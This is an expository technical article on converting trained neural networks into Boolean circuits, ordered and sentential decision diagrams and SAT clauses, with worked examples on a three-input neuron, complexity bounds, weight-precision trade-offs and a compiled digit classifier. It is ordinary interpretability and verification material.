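# Converting trained neural networks into Boolean circuits and graphs

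## How a neural network can be a Boolean function

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons, whose numerical parameters a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. A Boolean function is a rule that gives 0 or 1 for every combination of 0/1 inputs. A neural network that takes only 0s and 1s as input and outputs a single 0 or 1 therefore computes a Boolean function, whatever arithmetic it does in between. Every Boolean function can be computed by a Boolean circuit, an arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. Once a network has been converted into a circuit, people can analyze it with tools that chip designers and logicians built for other purposes. *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* (Brudermueller, Shung and colleagues, 2020) lists the advantages of logic: it runs directly in hardware, programs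 can verify it, and a person can sometimes read it.

An equivalent circuit always exists, because a truth table, which lists the output for every combination of inputs, can be converted into a circuit row by row. But a table for n inputs has 2ⁿ rows, so a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels, which has 256 inputs, would need about 10⁷⁷ rows. The practical challenge is to find a logical form without writing out the table, and to keep that form small enough to use.

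### From one neuron to a whole network

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through an activation function. Two common activations are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the ReLU, which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The step activation outputs 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, so a neuron that uses it outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, the negative of the bias. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, such a neuron computes a type of Boolean function called a threshold function.

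*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three inputs A, B and C, weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05, and bias −0.52. The example's truth table has eight rows.

| A | B | C | Sum with bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.52 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.57 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.62 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 |
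| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |

If C is 0, the output is 1 when at least one of A and B is 1; if C is 1, the output is 1 only when both are. This description doesn't need the original neuron's decimals, because a neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1 and threshold 1 has the same truth table.

When such neurons are stacked in layers, the first layer receives and outputs only 0s and 1s, so every later layer does too. Replacing each neuron with a circuit that has the same truth table, and connecting the circuits as the neurons were connected, gives a circuit whose output matches the network's on every input. A single sigmoid or ReLU neuron in a hidden layer breaks this construction because it can output a fraction. The network as a whole still computes a Boolean function if its inputs are bits and a cut-off turns its final number into 0 or 1, but not all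 of its neurons do.

### Turning numbers and categories into bits

Few data sets consist of bits, so their values have to be encoded. Categories are usually one-hot coded, which means that each possible value gets its own bit and only the bit for the actual value is set to 1. A blood type of A, B, AB or O becomes four bits. For a number, someone first has to choose cut points. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) uses a decision tree that divides age into under 18, 18 to 39, and 40 or over. One-hot coding turns an age of 25 into 010. Thermometer coding uses one bit per cut point and sets it to 1 if the number has reached that point. With the bits "at least 18" and "at least 40", an age of 10 becomes 00, 25 becomes 10 and 42 becomes 11. This keeps the order of the values, and neighbouring intervals differ in a single bit.

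In Darwiche's tree, the cut points come from the tree's own tests, so two people in the same intervals always get the same decision and the coding loses nothing the tree uses. A neural network has no such cut points. If its designers code age as intervals before training, the network cannot distinguish a 19-year-old from a 39-year-old in the same interval. Fletcher (1995), in *A Study of the Design and Analysis of Feed Forward Neural Networks*, instead left the inputs as real numbers. Each neuron in the first layer then makes a yes/no comparison, such as whether a pulse width is below 1.0429, and the logic starts at the second layer. A third option is to write each number in binary, as a processor does.

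Encoding inputs as bits can create combinations that never occur. Four one-hot bits have sixteen combinations, of which only four occur, and the thermometer code 01 would describe someone over 40 but under 18. Such combinations are called don't-cares because a circuit may output anything on them. That freedom helps to shrink the circuit, but a count over "all inputs" includes the impossible ones unless someone excludes them. Encoding also changes the distances between inputs. Changing a blood type flips two one-hot bits, so a claim that a decision survives any single bit flip doesn't cover any change of blood type.

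### Three routes from network to logic

The first route treats each neuron as a threshold function and works out its logic from the weights. Fletcher's method first makes all weights positive by replacing each negative weight on x with a positive weight of the same magnitude on NOT x and raising the threshold by that magnitude. It then lists the minimal sets of inputs whose weights together exceed the threshold. With weights 9, 4, 6 and 7 and a threshold of 14, these sets are inputs 1 and 3 (total 15), inputs 1 and 4 (16), and inputs 2, 3 and 4 (17). The neuron's rule is therefore (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₄) OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄).

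This translation is exact: it gives the same output as the given step network on every 0/1 input. Real-valued weights do not prevent this in principle. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020) point out in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* that computers store only rational numbers, and that scaling turns rational weights into integers without changing the function. But the computation required grows exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of inputs to the neuron. Shi and colleagues also offer a variant that needs less computation because it first cuts the weights to a few digits, but its result exactly matches only the neuron with the shortened weights.

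In the second route, the circuit carries out the network's arithmetic using multipliers, adders and comparators built from gates. The multipliers combine weights with activations, the adders sum the products, and the comparators handle the activation function. The activations need not be step functions, but every number must have a fixed number of bits. Brudermueller and colleagues therefore round every weight and activation to m bits, some of them after the binary point, and clip values that fall outside the range. With seven bits, three of them fractional, the available numbers are the multiples of 1/8 from −8 to 7.875. Truncated to this format, the example neuron has weights 1.125, 0.875 and −1 and bias −0.5, and its truth table stays the same. With no fractional bits, the parameters become 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the neuron outputs 1 instead of 0 when all inputs are 0. The circuit would have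 the same error because it computes exactly what the rounded network computes, which can differ from the output of the network that was trained and tested.

The rounding is optional and serves to keep the circuit small. A network on a computer already uses numbers of finite length, usually in a floating-point format. A circuit that copies that format and rounds after every operation, in the same order, matches the running network bit for bit. *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* (2023) shows that any network in a given floating-point format has an equivalent program of Boolean rules. This translation is exact, but every multiplication takes a great many gates, and the result is hard to read.

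The third route is to run the network on many examples, record its inputs and outputs, and train a model that is already logical in form to imitate them. In the standard terms, which Liu and colleagues use, "decompositional" methods derive a rule for each neuron from the network's structure, and "pedagogical" methods learn a rule from samples of behaviour. The method of Brudermueller and colleagues falls between the two. For each neuron, they record its rounded activations along with those of the previous layer, and train a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, on these records. They then turn each forest into a block of gates and connect the blocks in the same way as the neurons in the network.

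Examples specify only some rows of a truth table, so a fitted model's outputs on the remaining rows, the don't-cares, are guesses. Suppose a neuron gave 1 whenever the inputs a and b were both 1, and the records contain no case with a = 1 and b = 0. A tree fitted to these records may drop b and output 1 whenever a is 1. Each input dropped from a term doubles the number of combinations the term covers. Brudermueller and colleagues regard this as the source of generalisation, because the rule extends to unseen inputs close to the seen ones. It also causes errors when the network gives a different output on those unseen inputs. A fitted circuit is therefore not guaranteed to equal the network, and their agreement is measured as the share of test inputs on which they give the same answer. A proof about the circuit does not automatically apply to the network. Darwiche makes the same distinction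 among explanation methods in general: those that only query a classifier tend to scale better, while hard guarantees need access to the model itself.

Even an exact translation of a network into a circuit holds only for 0/1 inputs and for the weights at the time of translation. Similar limits apply in the opposite direction. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (September 2026) describes compiling a learned circuit into a ReLU network that reproduces it exactly, but the guarantee covers only Boolean inputs and may be lost if the network is trained further.

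The first attempts at such translations aimed to produce rules that people could read. In the early 1990s Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, extracted rules that an expert could follow from networks that were built from expert rules and then trained on data. Fletcher and Hinde (1994), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks as Boolean Transfer-Functions*, published an algorithm for converting networks into Boolean functions, and Fletcher's thesis a year later applied the approach to a controller for a glue dispenser and to a network that balanced a pole on a moving cart. Simplified, the pole balancer's rule was to follow the top of the pole. A less simplified version treated left and right differently, which cannot be correct, although the network had balanced the pole in tests. Fletcher also found that rules became intractable to compute for neurons with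 more than 40 inputs and meaningless to a reader well below that number. One character recogniser produced a rule with several thousand AND terms. Tsukimoto (1997), in *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks*, instead approximated each unit with a nearby Boolean function, using an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, though Liu and colleagues add that this holds only if one caps the length of the terms.

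### Where a step in place of a sigmoid goes wrong

In the thesis, Fletcher treated sigmoid neurons as thresholds, arguing that weights grow during training, so fewer and fewer inputs give a neuron an output far from both 0 and 1. This is often true but not guaranteed, and a small example shows how it can fail.

Replacing a network's hidden sigmoids with steps can change its answer. Suppose an output neuron has a bias of −1.5 and receives two hidden neurons, each with weight 1. If both hidden sigmoids output 0.6, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.3, which is below 0, so the network answers 0. With steps, each 0.6 becomes 1, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the network answers 1. The same thing happens whenever both hidden outputs are at least 0.5 but less than 0.75. The steps keep each hidden neuron on the same side of its threshold, but they remove the information that both were only just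 over it, which the output neuron depended on.

The same numbers illustrate Fletcher's argument. A sigmoid output of 0.6 corresponds to a sum of about 0.41. If further training made the hidden weights and biases ten times larger, the sum would be 4.1 and the output about 0.98, and the sigmoid and step versions would agree. Whether a particular network has hardened that far has to be measured.

In their work on digit images, Shi and colleagues also train with sigmoids and then replace them with step functions. Their compiler is exact, so the resulting circuit computes the same function as the step network. Any disagreement with the original sigmoid network arises before compilation, so detecting it requires running the original network as well as the circuit and the step network.

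### One function in several forms

The choice of graph determines how large the translation is and what it can be used for. The three-input neuron above is small enough to write out in each form. As a formula, it is [NOT C AND (A OR B)] OR [C AND A AND B].

An and-inverter graph (AIG) is a circuit made only of two-input AND gates and inverters, and its size is the number of AND gates. An OR has to go through inverters, since A OR B is the same as NOT (NOT A AND NOT B). The example takes four AND nodes:

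```
n1 = A AND B
n2 = (NOT A) AND (NOT B)
n3 = (NOT C) AND (NOT n2)
n4 = (NOT n1) AND (NOT n3)
output = NOT n4
```

Circuit-design programs handle AIGs with millions of nodes and are good at removing redundant nodes. AIGs are compact, but it can be very hard to find out whether any input makes the output 1.

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph of yes/no tests on inputs that ends in 0 or 1. In an ordered BDD (OBDD), every path tests the inputs in the same order. With the order A, B, C, the OBDD for the example tests A first and then B. If both are 1, the output is 1, and if both are 0, the output is 0. If they differ, the path leads to a shared C node, which outputs 1 if C is 0 and 0 if C is 1. The diagram has four test nodes, with one for A, two for B (one for each value of A) and one for C. Evaluating an input means following a single path.

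A sentential decision diagram (SDD) branches on formulas rather than on single inputs. One SDD for the example sorts each input into one of three cases by the values of A and B. If both are 1, the output is 1; if exactly one is 1, the output is NOT C; if both are 0, the output is 0. OBDDs are a special kind of SDD, and for some functions the smallest SDD is exponentially smaller than any OBDD.

The last form is a list of constraints for a SAT solver. Satisfiability (SAT) is the question whether some input makes a Boolean formula true, and the solver expects the formula as a set of clauses, each an OR of variables and negated variables, all of which must hold at once. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output g becomes three clauses:

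- (NOT g OR a)
- (NOT g OR b)
- (g OR NOT a OR NOT b)

The first two clauses prevent g from being 1 when either input is 0, and the third prevents g from being 0 when both inputs are 1, so together they allow only the gate's correct behaviour. At three clauses per gate, the four-node AIG yields twelve. To prove that the neuron never outputs 1 when A is 0 and C is 1, we add the clauses "output", "NOT A" and "C". The solver finds that no assignment satisfies all fifteen clauses, so the claim holds for every value of B. The same procedure applies to a network with hundreds of inputs, though the search may take exponentially long.

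### Decomposability, determinism and the price of quick answers

A SAT solver starts a new search for each question, and by itself it finds one satisfying input without counting them all. Counting them, called model counting, is easy if the circuit has the right structure. That structure consists mostly of two properties, both defined for circuits with inverters only at the inputs.

A circuit is decomposable if the parts that feed each AND gate share no variables. The parts are then independent, so if each can be true, all can be true together, and the fraction of inputs that satisfy the AND is the product of the fractions that satisfy its parts. This can fail when the parts share variables. For example, A and NOT A can each be true, but not both at once.

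A circuit is deterministic if no two parts that feed the same OR gate can be true at the same time. The shares of inputs that make each part true can then be added without double counting. The AIG above, read as (A AND B) OR (NOT C AND (A OR B)), is not deterministic, because A = B = 1 with C = 0 satisfies both parts. The first part is true for two of the eight inputs and the second for three, which add up to five, but the truth table has four 1s. The formula that splits on C avoids this overlap, and writing its A OR B as A OR (NOT A AND B) avoids the one further down. The share is then ½ × (½ + ¼) for C = 0 plus ½ × ½ × ½ for C = 1, which is one half of the eight inputs, or four. This calculation takes one pass from the inputs to the output, however many variables there are.

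A tractable circuit has a structure that lets us answer certain questions in time polynomial in the circuit's size. Each condition added to the structure increases the number of questions we can answer this way. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) systematically classifies structures by the questions they make easy.

| Structure | What becomes possible in polynomial time |
|---|---|
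| None required | None of the questions studied, unless P = NP |
| Decomposable | Deciding whether any input gives 1 |
| Decomposable and deterministic | Also counting such inputs, and checking whether a partial setting fixes the output at 1 |
| OBDD | Also deciding whether two diagrams compute the same function |

The check on partial settings matters for explanations. In the example, A = 1 and B = 1 together fix the output whatever C is, but neither does so alone. A minimal set of input values that fixes the output is called a prime-implicant explanation.

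Each step down the table can make the representation much larger. Darwiche and Marquis show, in part under standard assumptions of complexity theory, that for some functions the more constrained form must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the less constrained one. Combining two SDDs with AND or OR takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. This gives a simple way to compile a circuit gate by gate, but a long series of such steps can still produce an exponentially large diagram. A tractable form may also be hard to read. Darwiche and Marquis distinguish the languages in which people write and read logic from those into which programs compile it, and note that the most powerful compilation languages are unsuitable for people to interpret directly.

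## One neuron as a decision diagram

The three-input neuron from the previous section outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. Fletcher's method replaces the negative weight with a positive weight on the negated input. Because −1.05C equals 1.05(NOT C) − 1.05, the condition becomes 1.15A + 0.95B + 1.05(NOT C) ≥ 1.57. No single weight reaches 1.57, but any two add up to at least 2.00. So the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of A, B and NOT C are true.

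Few neurons have a rule that short. A general method has to build the diagram from the weights without anyone finding the rule first, and it can do this by keeping a running total.

### Merging partial sums

Suppose a program reads the inputs in the order A, B, C and adds up the weights of those that are 1. After A and B there are four possible totals, and after C there are eight. The program compares the final total with 0.52.

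| A | B | Total so far | If C = 0 | If C = 1 | Output from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, output 0 | −1.05, output 0 | always 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95, output 1 | −0.10, output 0 | NOT C |
| 1 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15, output 1 | 0.10, output 0 | NOT C |
| 1 | 1 | 2.10 | 2.10, output 1 | 1.05, output 1 | always 1 |

C has the same effect after a total of 0.95 as after 1.15, so the two paths can meet in a single C node. After a total of 0 or 2.10, the output no longer depends on C, so those paths can skip C and go straight to a terminal node. The result is the four-node OBDD from the previous section.

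In a larger neuron, checking every continuation takes too long. With fifteen of thirty inputs still to come, each total has 32,768 continuations. In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, which first appeared in 2003, Chan and Darwiche (2012) avoid this check by storing with each node an interval of totals that all give the same output for every continuation. When only C remains, totals below 0.52 lead to 0, totals from 0.52 up to but not including 1.57 lead to NOT C, and totals of 1.57 or more lead to 1.

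The intervals of earlier nodes follow from those of later ones. For example, at the B node on the path where A is 0, setting B to 0 leaves the total unchanged, so it must lie below 0.52. Setting B to 1 adds 0.95, and the new total must lie between 0.52 and 1.57. The node's interval is the range of totals that meet both conditions, from −0.43 up to 0.52. The same calculation gives the B node on the path where A is 1 the interval from 0.62 to 1.57. Whenever the algorithm reaches a depth with a new total, it looks for a stored node at that depth whose interval contains the total. If it finds one, it reuses that node. Otherwise it creates a node, builds both branches and computes the new interval from theirs.

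The interval at the top of the diagram shows how far the threshold can move without changing any output. Here it runs from −0.43 to 0.42, so the threshold could be any number above 0.10 and up to 0.95. In an example from Chan and Darwiche, a classifier combines three pregnancy tests with a prior probability of 0.87, and any prior from 0.684 up to 0.970 would lead to the same decisions.

They wrote the algorithm for naive Bayes classifiers. These classifiers estimate the odds of a yes/no condition by adding one number per observed feature to a starting value, then compare the total with a threshold. A neuron with a step activation does the same calculation, so the algorithm also works for such neurons, as Shi and colleagues point out.

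### How large the diagram can become

After k inputs there are at most 2ᵏ paths, so there are at most 2ᵏ nodes at that depth. The remaining n − k inputs can add at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different amounts to the total, and each amount sets a cutoff that the total so far must reach for the neuron to fire. These cutoffs divide the number line into at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 intervals, and each interval needs only one node. The number of paths grows with depth while the number of intervals shrinks, and they cross about halfway down, so the whole diagram has O(2^(n/2)) nodes. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm builds it in O(n·2^(n/2)) time.

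They also measured actual sizes, averaging over 100 random classifiers for each number of inputs.

| Inputs | Truth-table rows | Bound on nodes | Random order | Largest weight first | Smallest weight first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 99 | 64 | 56 | 51 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3,080 | 2,032 | 1,541 | 1,531 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 98,317 | 66,160 | 50,116 | 50,100 |

The diagram is far smaller than a truth table, but its size still grows exponentially, and the sizes measured for random classifiers are half to two thirds of the bound. Classifiers trained on real data had smaller diagrams relative to the bound. One for chess endgames with 36 features needed 59,905 nodes against a bound of 917,488, and one for mushrooms needed 43,638 against a bound of about 10⁸. Chan and Darwiche attribute this to the many learned probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A trained neuron has no counterpart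 to such probabilities because its weights are finite, so the random classifiers are probably a better guide to the size of its diagram. Chan and Darwiche considered up to 50 features practical, but for an image of 256 pixels, 2^(n/2) is already about 3 × 10³⁸.

A decision diagram of moderate size can be hard to read, even though it is exact and quick to query. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) compiled a naive Bayes classifier into an OBDD with 630 nodes. The classifier predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. They used the OBDD to compute all 30 prime-implicant explanations for one Republican, and the shortest listed nine votes that fix the prediction whatever the other seven are. Across all possible voting records, the classifier has 506 explanations, and each lists at least nine votes,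 more than half of the inputs.

### The order of the inputs

The bound of 2^(n/2) holds for any input order, but the actual size can depend heavily on the order chosen. In 1994, Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima proved the same bound in *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions* and constructed a function that reaches it. Its weights are 1, 2, 4 and so on, each used twice, and its threshold is half of their sum. With four inputs, the weights are 1, 2, 1 and 2 and the threshold is 3. If the diagram tests one input of each weight first, their total is 0, 1, 2 or 3. To reach the threshold, the other two inputs must then add at least 3, 2, 1 or 0, respectively. They can produce each of these sums exactly, so each total needs its own node. With 40 inputs, testing one input of each weight first leads to 2²⁰ nodes, about a million, at the halfway point. If inputs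 of equal weight are tested consecutively, as in 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, the diagram never needs more than three nodes at any depth.

For other functions, every order gives a large diagram. Hosaka and colleagues place n = k² inputs in a square grid and give the input in row i and column j the weight 2^(i−1) + 2^(j+k−1). With the threshold again at half of the sum, the diagram has at least 2^(√n/2) nodes at some depth, whatever the order. Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima, in *Size and Variable Ordering of OBDDs Representing Threshold Functions*, later raised the lower bound to the order of n·2^(c·n^(1−ε)), for a constant c and a small ε, much closer to the upper bound. No method can therefore give every threshold function an OBDD of polynomial size. However, these results concern specially constructed weights and very large n. At 256 inputs, the bound for the grid function is only 256 nodes at some depth,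 which rules out very little.

Takenaga, Kaneda and Yajima (1996) recall in *Variable Ordering and the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* that testing the largest weights first can give an exponentially larger diagram than the best order, even though those weights change the total the most. They also prove that reversing an order changes the number of nodes by at most n − 1. Chan and Darwiche's averages fit this result. At 30 inputs, largest-first and smallest-first differ by 16 nodes, and the theorem allows 29. Moving one input later in the order at most doubles the size of a threshold function's diagram, but it can square the size for Boolean functions in general. In Chan and Darwiche's experiments on real data, the worst order they tried gave a diagram at most about twice as large as the best. The exponential differences seem to need weights that few training runs would produce.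 The order makes no difference for the A, B, C neuron, because A, B and NOT C are interchangeable.

### Why compilation is hard, and when it is easy

Shih and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, even a cleverer algorithm cannot compile every such classifier into an OBDD in polynomial time. Their proof relies on number partitioning, the problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

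Number partitioning is the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. It can be turned into a question about a neuron that has one binary input per number, with that number as its weight, and outputs 1 when the weights of the inputs set to 1 add up to more than half of the total. Flipping all the inputs swaps the two groups, so if no equal split exists, exactly one setting in each such pair gives 1, and the neuron outputs 1 on half of all settings. If an equal split exists, both settings in its pair give 0, and the share falls below half. For the numbers 1, 2 and 4, four of the eight settings give 1. For 1, 2 and 3, where 1 + 2 = 3, only three do. Once the neuron is compiled into an OBDD, a program can count the settings that give 1 in a single pass. A fast method for compiling every neuron would therefore also solve number partitioning quickly,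 and that problem is NP-complete.

The difficulty thus comes from requiring a form that makes counting easy. A plain circuit that adds the weights and compares the sum with the threshold stays small, but it does not make counting fast.

Number partitioning is hard only when the numbers are long, because small whole numbers have few possible sums and a program can list them all. The same idea gives a much better bound for neurons whose weights and threshold are integers. Let W be the absolute value of the threshold plus the absolute values of all the weights. Shi and colleagues describe a construction, which they say was already known, that builds an OBDD with O(nW) nodes in O(nW) time. It fills in a table with one row per input and one column per possible total. Each cell is a node. Its 0-branch leads to the same column in the next row, and its 1-branch leads to the column in the next row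 shifted by the input's weight. A final row holds 1 for totals that reach the threshold and 0 for the rest.

Computer scientists call such an algorithm pseudo-polynomial because its running time grows with the size of the numbers, not just their length in digits. Each extra decimal digit makes W about ten times larger.

### The price of precision

This construction requires integer weights, so real-valued weights must be converted first. Multiplying the example's parameters by 10 and dropping the decimals gives weights of 11, 9 and −10 and a threshold of 5, so W is 35. The neuron still computes the same function, which we can prove here without a truth table. The sums nearest to the original threshold of 0.52 are 0.10 and 0.95, so every sum is at least 0.42 away from it. Cutting the four parameters to one decimal place changes each by less than 0.1, which moves any sum relative to the threshold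 by less than 0.4, so no sum can cross it.

Truncating the parameters to whole numbers lowers W to 2 but changes two of the eight outputs. The neuron makes the error for all-zero inputs noted in the previous section, and it also outputs 1 when A and C are 1 and B is 0. Rounding to the nearest whole number instead gives the equivalent neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1, whose W is only 4, so the method of shortening the weights can matter as much as the number of digits kept.

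Shi and colleagues measured the trade-off on a single neuron trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with 256 inputs, one for each pixel of a black-and-white image. They averaged the results over ten training runs with different random starting values. The neuron classified about 98.6% of the test images correctly with two digits of precision and about 97.8% with one. The diagram grew exponentially with the number of digits, and all ten runs ran out of memory at five digits. The pattern was similar across all 45 pairs of digits. The memory failure is unsurprising given the bound. If scaling turns the largest parameter into 10ᵖ for p digits, the table can have up to about 6.6 million cells at two digits and 6.6 billion at five.

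These percentages measure accuracy against the correct labels, not agreement with the original neuron. The rounded neuron can be as accurate as the original and still misclassify different images. Chan and Darwiche suggest compiling both versions and comparing the diagrams to test whether rounding changes any decision, but with 256 inputs the exact version may be far too large to compile. The simplest remedy is to use the two-digit neuron instead of the original, if 98.6% is accurate enough.

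### A construction that depends on the margin

*Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) uses boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The weak classifiers are the single inputs and their negations. The method doesn't change the neuron's weights or use a fixed order for the inputs.

The program starts with the neuron's complete truth table, which has 2ⁿ rows for n inputs. In each round it finds the input that best predicts the output on the rows it has not yet settled, and adds a layer of nodes that all test this input. It then merges nodes that have a similar share of rows with output 1. Nodes whose rows all have the same output lead to an end node. The program stops when an upper bound on the share of wrong rows falls below 1/2ⁿ. A single wrong row would make that share at least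 1/2ⁿ, so the finished diagram is exact.

When nodes that are merely similar are merged, the program may have to test the same input again further down, because their rows may need different treatment there. The result, which Tang and colleagues call an aligned BDD, is no longer an OBDD. A path through it may require an input to be 0 at one node and 1 at another. No assignment of inputs can follow such a path, so one-pass counting fails. For verification, Tang and colleagues turn the diagrams into circuits and test whether those circuits are satisfiable.

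The size of the diagram depends on the margin ρ, which measures how far the neuron's sums are from its threshold. With inputs coded as −1 and +1, a set of weights has a margin equal to the smallest distance between any sum and the threshold, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Many sets of weights compute the same function, and ρ is the largest margin among them. The example's trained weights give 0.27, but the weights 1, 1 and −1 give the maximum, 1/3. The diagram has O((n²/ρ⁴) ln(1/ρ)) nodes, so halving ρ makes the bound more than 16 times larger.

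The method is slow, taking O(2ⁿ · poly(1/ρ)) time, because the program needs every row of the truth table. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm takes only O(n·2^(n/2)) for a given order. Tang and colleagues compare their method with a search through all n! orders, but such a search is rarely necessary if ordinary orders differ by a factor of two. The method is practical for a filter with nine input pixels, which has only 512 rows, but infeasible for a neuron with 256 inputs. The size guarantee can also be loose. A majority vote among n inputs has a margin of 1/n, for which the formula gives about n⁶ ln n nodes, although an OBDD that counts the 1s needs only about n².

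In practice the diagrams were smaller than the guarantee suggests. Tang and colleagues built circuits for ten small image-recognition networks, neuron by neuron. They counted an average of 3,226 gates for boosting and 5,093 for exact OBDDs with the best of 100 random orders. Circuits from the fixed-precision method had 37,474 to 57,511 gates. However, truncating to four digits should hardly change a neuron with nine inputs, and the fully merged OBDD is unique for a given function and order. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from nodes left unmerged after the table was filled in, which makes it weak evidence against the fixed-precision method.

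### Approximate diagrams with a guaranteed error

The exponential growth disappears if a small share of wrong outputs is acceptable. Chubarian and Turán proved in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2020) that an OBDD can approximate any neuron with integer weights to within an error of ε. Its size is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of bits in the weights and 1/ε, so an additional digit in the weights no longer multiplies the size by ten.

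Their method also merges totals, even some that behave differently. At any depth, if a continuation leads to 1 from a lower total, it also leads to 1 from a higher one, so the probability of ending at 1 rises with the total. The algorithm keeps only the totals at which this probability has grown by a small factor, 1 + δ, and sends every other path to the next kept total above it. If δ is about ε/n, the combined error from all n levels stays below ε. The algorithm finds the totals to keep by binary search, so it doesn't have to build the full diagram.

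In the A, B, C neuron, totals of 0.95 and 1.15 after A and B lead to an output of 1 for one of the two values of C, and a total of 2.10 always does. Sending the first two totals to the "always 1" end would turn the function into A OR B, which wrongly outputs 1 for two of the eight inputs. Because the method only moves totals upwards, it never outputs 0 in place of 1. So if the approximate diagram never outputs 1 under some condition, neither does the original neuron. A proof that the diagram always outputs 1 does not carry over to the neuron.

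Chubarian and Turán's theorem also covers classifiers in which each feature may depend on one other feature. *Approximating bounded tree-width Bayesian network classifiers with OBDD* (2020) extends it to richer dependencies whose tree-width, a measure of how entangled they are, is below a fixed limit. Chubarian, Joyce and Turán (2025) study the explainability and complexity of the corresponding Boolean functions in *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width*. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) presents a new method for exact compilation and describes the previous state of the art as an algorithm based on merging equivalent sub-classifiers, the idea behind Chan and Darwiche's diagrams.

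The meaning of an error of ε depends on how likely each input is. Chubarian and Turán can measure error using the probability distribution that a Bayesian network classifier defines over its inputs. A neuron doesn't define one, so someone has to choose it, for instance by treating every pixel as an independent coin toss. Handwritten digits make up a tiny share of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images, so a diagram with an error of 1% under the coin-toss distribution could be wrong on every handwritten digit.

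## A digit classifier compiled into a circuit that answers counting questions

A whole network with 256 input pixels can be small enough to compile exactly, even though a single neuron with 256 inputs may be too large. Shi and colleagues showed this with networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 0 and 1, in 16 by 16 images where each pixel is either black or white.

The networks are convolutional, so a small set of weights, called a filter, moves across the image and produces a weighted sum at each position. The first layer moves a 3×3 filter in steps of two pixels, which gives a 7×7 grid of neurons. The second layer moves a 2×2 filter across that grid, again in steps of two, which gives a 3×3 grid. A final neuron takes these nine values and outputs 0 or 1. If each layer has a single filter, as this description suggests, training sets only 25 numbers (22 weights and three biases).

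Shi and colleagues report one accuracy per network but don't report how often its sigmoid and step versions agree, so their proofs apply only to the step networks. Each neuron has at most nine inputs, so the exact compiler based on Chan and Darwiche's algorithm can compile it without rounding its weights.

### From neurons to one SDD

A decision diagram converts easily into gates. A node that tests X and leads to g if X is 1 and to h if X is 0 becomes (X AND g) OR (NOT X AND h). Each neuron's part of the network's circuit is tractable, but the whole circuit usually is not. Neighbouring 3×3 windows overlap, so an AND gate in the second layer can receive two signals that depend on the same pixel, which means the circuit is no longer decomposable.

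To make it tractable again, Shi and colleagues compile it into an SDD. The program starts with a trivial SDD for each pixel, then moves up through the gates, combining the SDDs of each gate's inputs. The SDDs all follow a variable tree, a binary tree whose leaves are the inputs. *A Circus of Circuits* (2024) gives the exact conditions. Each OR gate belongs to a node of the tree. Each of the gate's branches pairs a condition on the variables to the left of that node, called a prime, with a formula on the variables to the right, called a sub. A gate's primes must exclude one another and together cover every case.

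In the SDD for the three-input neuron, the primes are the three cases for A and B, and the subs are 1, NOT C and 0. Every input makes exactly one prime true, so the circuit is deterministic. Primes and subs share no variables, so the circuit is also decomposable.

The SDDs of these networks stayed manageable. The network that distinguished 0 from 1 was 98.74% accurate, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. Tang and colleagues also convert neuron diagrams into a circuit and then into an SDD, and they expect a smaller circuit to give a smaller SDD. But a function has only one fully simplified SDD for a given variable tree, so a smaller circuit mainly reduces the work of building the SDD.

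Nobody can read a graph with 28,735 edges. Its value lies in the questions that a program can answer with it.

### Which pixels fix a decision

*Explaining Classifiers* (Shih, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds all prime-implicant explanations for one input. Each explanation is a minimal set of the input's values that fixes the output. The algorithm goes through the variables one by one and searches separately for explanations that leave each variable out and those that include it.

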